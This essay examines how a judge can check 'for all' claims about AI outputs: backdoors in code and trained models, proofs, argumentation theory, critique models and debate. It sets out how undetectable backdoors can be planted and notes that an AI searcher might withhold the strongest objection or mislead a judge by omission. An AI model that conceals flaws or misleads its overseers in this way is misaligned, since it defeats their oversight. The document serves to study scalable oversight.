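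A tester can do better by reading the code than by trying random inputs. Some tools search a program for comparisons with fixed data that unlock otherwise unreachable functions, and others look for a route to a privileged state that avoids the login. If a tool finds such a comparison or route, the judge has a possible counterexample to examine. If it finds nothing, the judge learns less, because according to Thomas and Francillon the existing tools rely on incomplete models of what a backdoor is. They add that the vast majority of known backdoors were found by laborious manual analysis.

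### What the halting problem and Rice's theorem rule out

No method can decide, for every program, whether it ever violates its specification. This is because no general method can solve the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program eventually stops on a given input or runs forever.

Suppose that a program H could always answer correctly whether a given program stops on a given input. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to check whether p stops when given its own text. D then does the opposite, running for ever if H answers "stops" and stopping if H answers "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, it therefore stops exactly if H answers that it doesn't. H is wrong about D, which contradicts the assumption.

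No method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it contains a backdoor. Take any program that does nothing unauthorised, and add an unauthorised bank transfer as its final step. The new program violates its specification if and only if the original halts, so a method that could always identify violations correctly would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of a program's input-output behaviour, except those that all programs have or that none have.

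Strictly, these theorems are about programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so in principle one could run a program until it stopped or repeated a state. But one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so this is impractical.

In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a version of Rice's theorem for tools that judges might use. Their "verifier" takes a program and a claim about it, and always finishes with either "true" or "don't know". A verifier is sound if it never answers "true" to a false claim. They prove that, apart from trivial cases, a sound verifier can't answer "true" to every true claim about input-output behaviour. A judge who accepts code only when a sound verifier answers "true" will therefore reject some programs that meet the specification, but will never accept one that violates it.

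It is still possible to prove something about one particular program. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers replaces the pair (a, b) with (b, r), where r is the remainder of a divided by b, and repeats this until the second number is 0. The remainder is always smaller than b and never negative, so the second number shrinks at every step and must reach 0. This proves that the program stops for every one of the infinitely many pairs.

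Some security proofs let a judge verify a claim about every run of a program by checking its lines one at a time. Suppose a program has a setting called "admin" that unlocks everything, and the claim is that admin is on only if the user has entered the right password. The judge has to check that admin is off at the start and that no line can turn it on without the password. The program has finitely many lines, so the judge can finish this check even if there are infinitely many possible runs. A statement that remains true at every step, like this one about admin, is called an invariant.

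Finding an invariant can be much harder than checking one. Cousot and colleagues prove that any tool that finds true statements about programs can be converted into an equally powerful tool for checking them. When there are infinitely many possible statements, no general method can convert a checking tool into an equally powerful finding tool. It therefore makes sense to require whoever writes the code to supply the invariant.

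### Proofs for code that AI systems write

Amrollahi and colleagues argue that tests of AI coding ability should require such proofs. A model would submit a program and a proof that the program meets a formal specification on every allowed input, and a small, trusted checker would verify the proof. They point out that when researchers added more tests to HumanEval, a popular set of short programming tasks, about a third of the solutions that had passed were found to be wrong.

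They also measured how often models could provide the proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 wrote programs for two sets of small tasks in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs. If a program passed its tests, the model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and, if those failed, up to 50 more to prove that the program violated the specification on some allowed input.

| | Opus 4.6, Verina | GPT-5.1, Verina | Opus 4.6, VeriBench | GPT-5.1, VeriBench |
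|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 189 | 189 | 153 | 153 |
| Proved correct | 29 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Proved incorrect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed tests, nothing proved | 113 | 101 | 59 | 43 |

(The remaining programs failed a test or did not compile.)

The last row counts missing proofs and is not an estimate of how many programs contain errors. As Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge, the zeros could mean that the programs were right or that the models failed to find the errors. Newer models have written much longer machine-checked proofs, including parts of the planning proof described earlier, so they would probably do better.

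The paper also examines six real bugs that programmers had already found and fixed. For each, a formal specification distinguishes the faulty version from the corrected one, but the project's own tests don't. A specification can therefore exclude such bugs, though someone writing it before the bug was found might not have thought to include the relevant requirement.

### What the proof has to cover

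A judge who has read a proof about source code still has to ask what else affects the program when it runs. Let e stand for everything outside the source code, and let A(e) be the assumptions that the proof makes about it. With → for "if … then", the proof establishes:

∀x ∀e (A(e) → S(C, x, e))

The judge takes whatever is in A on trust. The main items are usually these:

| Part of the system | Usual assumption | How to avoid relying on it |
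|---|---|---|
| Compiler, which translates source code into machine code | The translation is faithful | Prove the claim about the machine code, or use a compiler that has its own correctness proof |
| Dependencies, such as libraries by other people | Each does what its documentation describes | Include their code in the proof |
| Hardware and its built-in software | It carries out instructions as documented | Inspect it separately |
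| Timing and interruptions | They make no difference | Include them among the inputs |

Each of these can hide a violation. Ken Thompson warned in 1984 that a doctored compiler can add a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source code. Thomas and Francillon note that manufacturers have unknowingly shipped devices with backdoors in third-party software, and that researchers have demonstrated a backdoor in a hard drive's built-in software. A trigger can depend on the date, so "every input" has to include the computer's clock. If a program updates a file in two steps, a power failure between them may leave the file inconsistent.

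A proof can also be based on a wrong model of the machine. If it treats the computer's integers as unlimited, it will miss the error in Java's search routine, just as the tests did.

### Is checking code easier than writing it?

Most code comes without a proof, so the judge has to decide how much to trust a search for flaws. Two alignment researchers, John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, disagreed about this in the comments on Wentworth's post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. (Christiano is also a co-author of *AI safety via debate*.)

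People often cite P and NP to support the intuition that checking work is easier than doing it. In his post, Wentworth points out that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the intuition may not hold elsewhere. His counterexample is the halting problem, since anyone can write a program that halts but no method can determine whether an arbitrary program does.

Christiano replied that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into committing it. He thought the halting example depended on borderline cases. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches, he can ask for a taller one. Likewise, if he asks for a program that halts and can't tell whether it does, he can send it back.

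Wentworth argues that the judge's task is hard because the claim is a "for all" and because there is an adversary. The judge has to be right about every input, while the adversary looks for one the judge will get wrong. Sending back doubtful programs doesn't help when a program with a backdoor looks safe. He adds that if missing an error in a paper carried the death penalty, almost nobody would feel competent to review one. His best example is that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure.

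Christiano agreed that in arbitrary software, an attacker can concentrate on hiding one flaw while a defender has to watch the whole program. But he argued that AI systems can point out flaws, and that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. He had looked at entries from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking C code, and he thought laypeople could recognise the tricks quickly once they knew where to look. He asked for an example of a vulnerability that remains hard to confirm. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, similarly argues in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program but can much more easily judge whether a bug that a model reports is real.

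Wentworth answered that flaws of the kind Christiano asked for would be hard to recognise, so it means little that nobody has produced one. He also cited juries, which he considers so unreliable that ordinary people must often fail to see a problem even after a lawyer explains it. Another participant objected that juries may go wrong for other reasons, such as unclear instructions. Christiano thought the question was easier to test than Wentworth suggested. One can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and if people can't agree whether a vulnerability is real, someone can try to attack the system with it.

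Wentworth and Christiano can both be right because they are discussing different claims. Wentworth is discussing the claim that no input violates the specification, ∀x S(C, x), and Christiano the claim that one particular input x₀ violates it, ¬S(C, x₀). Confirming a flaw refutes the first claim, but fixing that flaw doesn't establish that the program is safe. As another participant in the discussion objected, someone who fixes each flaw an AI system reports still doesn't know whether any remain.

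The chance that a program that passes is still flawed depends on how likely the system is to find a flaw if there is one. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 programs contain a flaw, that a critic finds 90 of them, and that the judge confirms those 90 and raises no false alarms. Of the 910 programs that pass, 10 (1.1%) are flawed. If the critic finds only 50 of the flawed programs, 50 of the 950 that pass (5.3%) are flawed.

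Researchers can measure these rates by hiding flaws in programs and recording how many a critic finds, how many the judge confirms and how long this takes. Experiments with backdoored code, discussed later, do much of this. To bear on the disagreement, the experiments should use flaws chosen by a capable adversary, since a critic that finds 90% of clumsy flaws may find far fewer carefully hidden ones. The results would support Christiano if the rates stayed high as the adversary became more capable, and Wentworth if critics began to miss flaws or judges needed weeks to confirm them.

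The judge can also make the task easier by changing what the author has to provide. It is hard to tell whether a very large number is the product of two primes, but easy if the author supplies the primes. Similarly, some websites accept comments in a simple format such as Markdown instead of HTML, because it is hard to verify that a piece of HTML is harmless.

### What theorems show about trained models

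A trained model is also a program, but its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers that no one chose individually. There is usually no specification to prove that the model meets, and no line of code that a judge can recognise as a backdoor. Theorists have therefore asked whether a judge could detect a backdoor even in principle.

The 2022 paper with the loan example proves two limits on detecting backdoors in classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. The first applies when the judge can run the model but not look inside it. If secure digital signatures exist, someone can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The second applies even when the judge can see the entire model and its training data. For certain training methods that begin with random features,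 no efficient algorithm can tell whether the model has a backdoor, assuming that particular problems in cryptography and statistics are hard. The second result covers only networks with one hidden layer, so it does not apply directly to large language models.

Still, suppose a training method guaranteed that small changes to an input never altered the model's answer, but also allowed an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that there would then be two models that no efficient judge could tell apart: one where every input is safe from small changes, and one where every input has a small change that reverses the answer.

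One proposal is to check the training instead of the model. The judge could supply the random numbers used in training, and the company could prove that it had run the agreed method. This would make training considerably more expensive, and it wouldn't be enough if the judge relied on the company to choose the method.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the negative results to deep networks and to judges with unlimited computing time. The backdoor gives its owner pairs of very different inputs that produce unusually similar outputs, which might let a harmful input pass as a harmless one. The theorem has three conditions:

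- the first layer must be a fixed random one that compresses its input,
- the remaining layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and
- the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range.

If the first layer compresses strongly, the honest and backdoored models are so similar statistically that even unlimited computation barely helps to distinguish them. Honest models contain such pairs too, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them efficiently without the backdoor. The claim about code, that no such pair exists, is therefore false for both models. The difference lies in people's knowledge, because someone knows how to find the pairs in the backdoored model.

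A judge might have more success with backdoors that enter a model only through its training labels. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender can reconstruct the rule that recognises the triggers of any such backdoor. The defender needs full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. With those examples, the defender can repeat the attacker's training and obtain a model that recognises the same triggers. In experiments on four language models, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. But Kaneko distinguishes reconstruction from detection, because reconstruction requires examples of triggers, and a judge who is still asking whether there is a backdoor may have none.

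Another approach is to examine each input when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses how inputs are distributed and picks a function f from a known class.
2. Chance selects a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the class that gives a different answer from f on the trigger but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
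4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the second function with the trigger, and has to say which.

A class is defendable if there exists a defender strategy that works well for all distributions and all choices of f, on average over triggers, even if the attacker chooses as well as possible in step 3. With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is 1 − VC × ε, up to a constant factor in the second term, and never less than one half. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs for which its functions can give every possible combination of yes and no outputs. Rules of the form "yes if the number is at least t" have dimension 1, because none of them can give yes for a smaller number and no for a larger one.

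A defender can detect whether an input triggers a backdoor by learning the function from random examples, which the backdoor rarely affects, and checking whether the learned function and the model give the same answer on that input. Any class of functions that can be learned efficiently can therefore be defended efficiently. Small decision trees are even easier to defend when all inputs are equally likely, because the check takes about as long as running the tree once. But the class of all circuits of reasonable size has no efficient defence, assuming that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that any two with the same behaviour look alike.

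All of these positive results depend on the trigger being chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues explain that if attackers could choose the trigger themselves, they could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor. A real attacker may well have a particular trigger in mind.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping round at some fixed limit, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. One can compute x + y by choosing a random number u, using the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then using it again to add the results. Each of the three steps fails about 15% of the time, so the final answer is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Because this is less than half, repeating the process with many choices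 of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

This works because addition has a regular structure that lets one replace a suspicious question with random ones. For trained models, the theorems need a similar assumption about the correct answers. They must be close to a linear function, a polynomial or a function with a few dominant patterns. The model itself can be as malicious as its maker likes. The setting differs from the game above in several ways:

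| | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the distribution of inputs and the correct answers? | The attacker | Not the attacker |
| Who chooses the input to protect? | Chance | The attacker |
| What can the defender use? | The full model | Only the model's answers, and in some cases correctly labelled examples |
| What must the defender do? | Recognise a trigger | Give an answer that is accurate on average and almost unaffected by any backdoor |

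No one has shown that the correct answers to questions people ask a language model have the structure that backdoor removal requires. The UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists the general question of when defence is possible as an open problem. It also lists the more specific problem of finding a natural class of functions that can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently. Christiano and colleagues suggest circuits with few layers as a candidate.

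## What must a judge check to accept that no stronger counterargument exists?

An AI system argues that the water from a town's new well is safe to drink. It also presents the strongest objection it could find, o₀, and claims that no stronger one exists, which is ∀o ¬Stronger(o, o₀) in the notation used earlier. The judge is the town's health officer, who has to decide whether to open the well. The officer cares about o₀ only as a guide to whether the argument survives every objection, and "survives" could mean two things.

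It could mean that no objection is stronger than the argument itself. Writing a for the argument, this is:

∀o ¬Stronger(o, a)

Or it could mean that every objection has an adequate reply:

∀o ∃r Answers(r, o)

The claim about strength requires a ranking. If the officer can place the argument and all the objections on one scale, she needs to compare the argument only with o₀, the strongest objection, because an argument at least as strong as o₀ is at least as strong as the rest. Without such a scale, she can't use that comparison to judge the argument against the other objections.

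The claim about replies doesn't require a scale, because the officer only has to decide whether a particular reply answers a particular objection. As with the festival plans, though, the claim is harder to refute, because a critic who produces an objection must also show that no reply answers it.

One of the two claims can be true while the other is false. Suppose the argument rests on a single laboratory test. "The laboratory's instrument was broken that day" is a very strong objection, but it has a complete reply if a technician repaired the instrument before the test. "Nobody tested for arsenic" may seem minor to an officer who has never heard of arsenic in the region, but if it has no reply, the claim about replies is false. When people call an objection strong, they often mean that it is hard to reply to.

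### Sets of arguments that defend themselves

A reply can be wrong too, so "adequate" needs a definition. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gives one that ignores what the arguments are about. An argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a record of which arguments attack which. Three definitions do the work:

- A set S is conflict-free if no argument in S attacks an argument in S.
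- S defends an argument x if, for every argument that attacks x, some argument in S attacks the attacker.
- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its own members.

An argument a is defensible if it belongs to an admissible set. In symbols, there exists a conflict-free set S containing a such that:

∀x ∈ S ∀y (y attacks x → ∃z ∈ S z attacks y)

Here is the dispute about the well.

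- A: The water is safe, because the laboratory found no lead in it.
- B: The laboratory's instrument was out of order that day.
- C: The repair log shows that a technician fixed it before the test.
- D: That entry in the log is about a different instrument.

Suppose there are three arguments, A, B and C, where B attacks A and C attacks B. The set {A, C} is admissible because C attacks the only argument that attacks A, and nothing attacks C, so A can be accepted.

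If we now add D, which attacks C, no admissible set contains A, because only C defends A and nothing defends C against D. The set {B, D} is admissible, and A is no longer accepted, even though the evidence for A hasn't changed and nobody has found a new objection to A itself. If someone then showed that the log entry was about the right instrument, A would be accepted again.

D has nothing to do with water, and a critic who looked only for objections to A might never find it. The officer therefore has to ask for a search that also covers objections to the replies A depends on.

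Sometimes two arguments attack each other. In one of Dung's examples, Richard Nixon was a Republican, which suggests he was not a pacifist, and a Quaker, which suggests he was. Each argument defends itself by attacking the other, so each forms an admissible set on its own. A credulous judge accepts an argument if it belongs to some preferred extension, meaning an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. A sceptical judge accepts it only if it belongs to every preferred extension. A more cautious judge might start with the arguments that nothing attacks, add the arguments that these defend, and repeat until nothing changes. The result is called the grounded extension, which is empty in the Nixon example. A credulous rule would be a poor choice for a question about drinking water, because it can accept both an argument and its opposite.

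In *A reasoning model based on the production of acceptable arguments*, Amgoud and Cayrol combine attacks between arguments with the arguments' relative strength. An attack fails if the judge strictly prefers the argument under attack to the attacker. If three laboratories had agreed about the lead, the officer might rank A above B, and A would then stand whatever happened to C and D. Amgoud and Cayrol also use a tree of dialogues to prove that an argument is acceptable. The defender must meet every attack but needs only one successful reply to each. Having the last word in one dialogue therefore doesn't prove that the argument is acceptable, just as winning one play of Hintikka's game doesn't prove that a claim is true.

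### How hard the check is once the arguments are listed

*Coherence in Finite Argument Systems* (Dunne and Bench-Capon, 2002) collects what is known about how hard these questions are when the list of arguments is finite.

| Question | Class |
|---|---|
| Is this set admissible? | P |
| Does A belong to some preferred extension? | NP-complete |
| Is this set a preferred extension? | coNP-complete |
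| Does A belong to every preferred extension? | Π₂P-complete |

("Complete" means that the question is among the hardest in its class. Π₂P is the counterpart of Σ₂P in which "for all" comes before "there exists".)

The question of whether an argument is defensible is in NP, even though its formula has three quantifiers ("there exists", "for all", "there exists"). Only the first ranges over sets of arguments, and n arguments form 2ⁿ sets. The other two range over the n arguments themselves, which a judge can check one by one. A system can therefore prove that A is defensible by giving the judge a single admissible set that contains A.

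A sceptical judge must check much more, because A has to belong to every preferred extension. This holds exactly when every admissible set is part of an admissible set that contains A. There may be exponentially many admissible sets to check, and there is probably no short certificate that covers them all.

A short witness doesn't guarantee a short dispute either. Dunne's *On Concise Encodings of Preferred Extensions* cites a proof that one standard dialogue method for showing that an argument is defensible can take exponentially many moves.

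All of this assumes the list of arguments is complete. Dung works throughout with an "arbitrary but fixed" framework, in which everyone knows the arguments and agrees on which attack which. The classes in the table measure the work of evaluating the arguments, not the work of finding them.

*Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks* relaxes the assumption a little by marking some arguments and attacks as uncertain. An argument is stable if its status is the same however the uncertainties turn out. If the officer knows that someone is still checking the log, D is an uncertain argument and A is not stable. With the grounded extension, finding an argument's status takes polynomial time, but deciding whether the argument is stable is coNP-complete. A single combination of uncertain arguments that changes the status disproves stability, but twenty uncertain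 arguments allow about a million combinations. Hundreds of people a day have used an online trade fraud reporting system since 2019 that checks for stability to avoid asking unnecessary questions.

Even here, someone has to have thought of D before anyone can mark it as uncertain.

### Knowledge and safety without defeaters

Philosophers ran into a similar "for all" claim when they tried to define knowledge. A well-supported belief can still be true only by luck. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, Henry drives through a town full of fake barns and happens to look at one of the few real ones. He correctly believes that he sees a barn, but it seems wrong to say he knows it.

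In 1969 Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson proposed that knowledge based on evidence is justified true belief that nothing defeats. A defeater is a true statement that would destroy the justification if the person learned of it. Henry's is "nearly everything here that looks like a barn is a fake". If e is the evidence for a belief h, the simplest version of the requirement is:

∀d (d is true → e and d together still justify h)

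But this rules out too much. Suppose you see Tom Grabit steal a library book. Unknown to you, Tom's mother has told people that Tom was abroad and that his identical twin was in the library. It is true that she told them this, and if you heard about it, you would no longer be justified in blaming Tom. But she is a compulsive liar, and there is no twin. Surely you knew all along that Tom took the book.

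One reply is that a genuine defeater must itself be undefeated. Mrs Grabit's testimony doesn't count, because the fact that she lies defeats it. This reply changes the requirement from "no defeater exists" to "for every defeater there exists something that defeats it". The new requirement has the same structure as the claim about replies, and it is equally vulnerable to a further argument like D.

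Lehrer and Paxson answer differently, according to Hauptli's (2013) *Lecture Supplement on Lehrer & Paxson's "Knowledge"*. They count a truth as a defeater only if the person was completely justified in believing it false. You had no opinion about what Tom's mother had been saying, so her testimony is not a defeater. (A further clause deals with irrelevant truths.) D would meet this condition, because the officer trusted the log and so was justified in believing that the entry was about the right instrument.

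Misleading defeaters are also a practical problem for oversight. An AI critic could talk a judge out of a sound conclusion without stating anything false, by reporting Mrs Grabit's testimony and leaving out that she is a compulsive liar.

Engineers have adopted the philosophers' vocabulary. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system meets its safety requirements. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose an "indefeasibility criterion" that requires engineers to search systematically for defeaters and record how they dealt with them. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think the conclusion is false, as a second laboratory's discovery of lead would. An undercutting defeater, like the broken instrument, makes the test worthless as evidence but leaves open whether the water is safe. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases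 using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) gives reducing confirmation bias as a further reason to search actively for defeaters.

No judge can meet the criterion literally, because nobody can show that no defeater remains to be found. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar and Hunter, 2025) adds that the search for defeaters has no agreed structure, so a team may not know where it failed to look. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives a more modest version of the criterion, under which a case is incomplete until the team has either dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. The team can then approve a system despite some doubts, provided it writes them down.

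That rule is sensible, but it replaces "no defeater exists" with "we have dealt with every defeater on our list". The better the search for defeaters, the closer the second claim comes to the first. Gohar and Hunter's seven categories of defeater give searchers places to look. The template in *Defeater Cards* (2026) has fields for each defeater's reviewers, their expertise and the remaining risk, which is roughly what a judge would need to know.

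### When a failed search is evidence

The calculation for the critic that searched 1,000 programs also works for objections. Let p be the officer's probability that a decisive objection exists, meaning one with no adequate reply, and q the probability that a search would have reported it. If a search without false alarms reports nothing, p falls to:

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

The search makes no difference if q is 0 and settles the question if q is 1. The value of q depends on how capable the searcher is, how long it looks and whether it would disclose what it finds.

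Suppose p is 50% and the searcher can recognise 80% of the decisive objections that might exist. If an objection is one the searcher can recognise, one search has a 90% chance of finding it.

| Search that reports nothing | Probability that a decisive objection exists |
|---|---|
| One search, with full disclosure | 22% |
| Ten searches, with full disclosure | 17% |
| One search, disclosing half of what it finds | 39% |
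| Any number of searches, disclosing nothing | 50% |

Nine extra searches achieve little because they all miss the same 20% of objections. An officer who wrongly treated the ten searches as independent would put the final probability at about 3 in a million. It would help more to ask a different kind of searcher, such as a water chemist who has never worked with the AI system.

The third and fourth rows matter most when the system that made the argument also searched for counterarguments. It may have an incentive to withhold the best objection, and more computing time doesn't remove that incentive. One remedy, which debate is based on, is to give the search to a second system that is rewarded for a successful objection.

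The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued that even honest and thorough searchers tend to overestimate how many of the possibilities they have considered. Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if they have thought of the true theory. Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) uses the history of science to show that they often hadn't. Darwin, for instance, explained heredity by particles that travel from all over a parent's body to the reproductive organs. He did not consider that parent and child might be alike because both grow from the same inherited material, although that idea fitted his evidence about as well. Stanford calls such possibilities unconceived alternatives and concludes that today's best theories probably have some too.

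One objection is that science now has far more people and better methods, so Darwin's failures are a poor guide to the present. Stanford has replied that funding by peer review may make scientists less willing to explore radical ideas than they used to be. Stanford's argument seems weaker where the possibilities are few and well understood, as with the ways a lead test can go wrong. It is a much more serious worry for an argument that a new kind of AI system is safe.

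In cryptography, for example, "nobody can break this cipher in a reasonable time" is a "for all" claim about methods of attack. Most ciphers in use have no proof of it, and people trust them because experts have tried to break them and failed. On December 5, 2026, in a joint statement with Anthropic, OpenAI announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so everyone who had looked and found nothing had missed them.

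The companies did not name the algorithms, so there is no way to tell how many years people had spent looking for weaknesses in them. It was presumably many, since the cryptography is widely used on the internet. Two companies found weaknesses separately, within months, which suggests that earlier searchers were limited more by their abilities than by bad luck.

The companies told the US government first and are still withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. For a while, anyone relying on the published literature would have seen no sign of weaknesses that two research groups already knew about. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, though according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*, the US National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat".

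If an officer learns that a new kind of searcher has found such a flaw, she should be less confident in other systems that only the old searchers have examined. But a stronger searcher's failure to find a flaw is better evidence that none exists than a weaker searcher's failure. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), hopes that AI attacks will give people "real confidence" in the mathematical problems that survive them. Those problems will need testing again when the next generation of models arrives.

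### What happened when models searched for flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much a model could help people find flaws in an answer. They trained language models to write critiques, which are short statements of what is wrong with an answer. The answers were summaries of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. Paid labelers listed as many flaws as they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

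Labelers who had the model's help listed about 50% more flaws than those working alone. They found at least one flaw in 78% of model-written summaries, compared with 54% without help. Because the longer lists could just contain more false alarms, labelers also checked summaries in which a person had deliberately hidden a flaw. They found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The share of listed flaws that the summary's author considered valid hardly changed (71% with help, 73% without).

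This is a clear improvement, but when a search misses 55% of hidden flaws, finding none is weak evidence that a summary is sound. If half of all summaries had a hidden flaw, a summary would still have about a 35% chance of containing one after a labeler with help found nothing, compared with 42% after a labeler without help found nothing.

The search for flaws was probably incomplete too. In an earlier test, labelers found an average of 0.74 flaws per summary without critiques, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight, in about the same time.

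Saunders and colleagues also asked whether models can state all the flaws they recognise. They had a model write two summaries and tried two ways of choosing between them. The first was to pick the summary that the model considered less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, the model criticised both summaries, people judged how serious the critiques were, and the summary with the less serious critiques was picked. The model's direct judgement led to better choices, by about as much for big models as for small ones.

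So the models may have noticed flaws that they did not put into words, which would lower q without any dishonesty. There is a less worrying explanation, though. A model might guess from the style that a careless labeler wrote the summary, and mark it down without having noticed any particular flaw. On simpler tasks the results were mixed. Direct judgement did better on a logic puzzle, while critiques did better on adding numbers and on reading comprehension, perhaps because the program that checked the critiques was never wrong. Either way, a judge who hears only "this is flawed" has no counterexample to check. (Debate has a related problem with arguments that everyone knows to be flawed although nobody can find the flaw.)

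An appendix relates critiques to the complexity classes described earlier. If people show a model how to do a task, they can teach it only what they can do themselves, which corresponds to P. If they judge its finished answers, the corresponding classes are NP and coNP. And if they judge only critiques of its answers, the corresponding class is Σ₂P, because the training looks for an answer to which there is no good critique:

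∃a ∀c ¬Recognise(c, a)

Recognise(c, a) means that a person recognises c as a valid critique of a, so an answer satisfies the formula if its only flaw is one that people cannot recognise. Saunders and colleagues suggest training another model to criticise the critiques, which would add a quantifier to the formula.

They also tested a two-step debate, in which one model answers, another criticises, and the judge accepts the answer unless the critique is helpful. They used a model's prediction of helpfulness in place of the human judge. The task was to tell honest summaries from misleading ones. Choosing the best of many critiques made the verdicts more accurate, but they never matched the accuracy of the model's direct judgement and seemed to level off below it.

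This is a negative result for one simple form of debate on one task. Saunders and colleagues point out that their helpfulness model may have given nitpicks higher scores than serious flaws. The task also took people ten minutes at most, so they could judge the summaries quite well without a debate. Other researchers have since tested debate with judges who know less than the debaters.

AI critics have improved since 2022. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a critic for computer code. Reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where the code had a naturally occurring error, and models caught more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review code. But the critics also reported bugs that did not exist. Teams of a person and a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent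 ones.

Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Adding critics from different companies may therefore be more like repeating the same search than like consulting a specialist with different knowledge.

By the summer of 2026, models were finding flaws that specialists had missed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that researchers found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The model needed about 60 hours for this work, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The other speeds up an existing attack on a shortened version of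 AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affects any system in use.

The HAWK attack is much easier to confirm than the improvement to the AES attack. As Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), anyone can run the HAWK attack against a weaker version of the scheme and see within hours that it recovers secret keys and forges signatures. A machine-checked proof could help confirm the AES result, but here too experts would have to check the theorem statement. In the exchange with Wentworth about code, Christiano asked for a vulnerability that remains hard to confirm after someone has pointed it out. The AES result is at least a mild example, since confirming it takes specialists as well as a computer.

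## How can a debate reduce such a claim to one check, and when does that fail?

The assurances about the plan, the code and the objection each contain a "for all" that the judge can't settle by searching. In a debate, a second AI system does the searching, and it wins if it can show the judge a counterexample. Irving and colleagues describe the basic game as follows:

1. Two systems, Alice and Bob, receive a question.
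2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner.

The debate is a zero-sum game, and training rewards each system for winning. The full game is needed only during training. If training works, the systems open with answers they can defend, so a user can stop after step 2.

Debate relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. They also prove a theorem about what debate could achieve in principle if a fast algorithm replaced the human judge.

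### From direct judgement to a long debate

The theorem comes at the end of a comparison between training methods and the complexity classes described earlier. As before, H is the fast judge and q is the question.

| Statements | Formula | Class | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | Supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Games with two rounds |
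| n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … ∃xₙ₋₁ H(q, x₀, …, xₙ₋₁) | ΣₙP | Games with n rounds |
| Grows with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

If a debate has no statements, the judge answers alone. If it has one, the system proposes something the judge can check. If it has two, Alice proposes an answer and Bob objects to it. For example, if Alice claims that the largest group of mutual friends on Facebook has exactly 300 members, she names those 300 people and Bob tries to name a group of 301.

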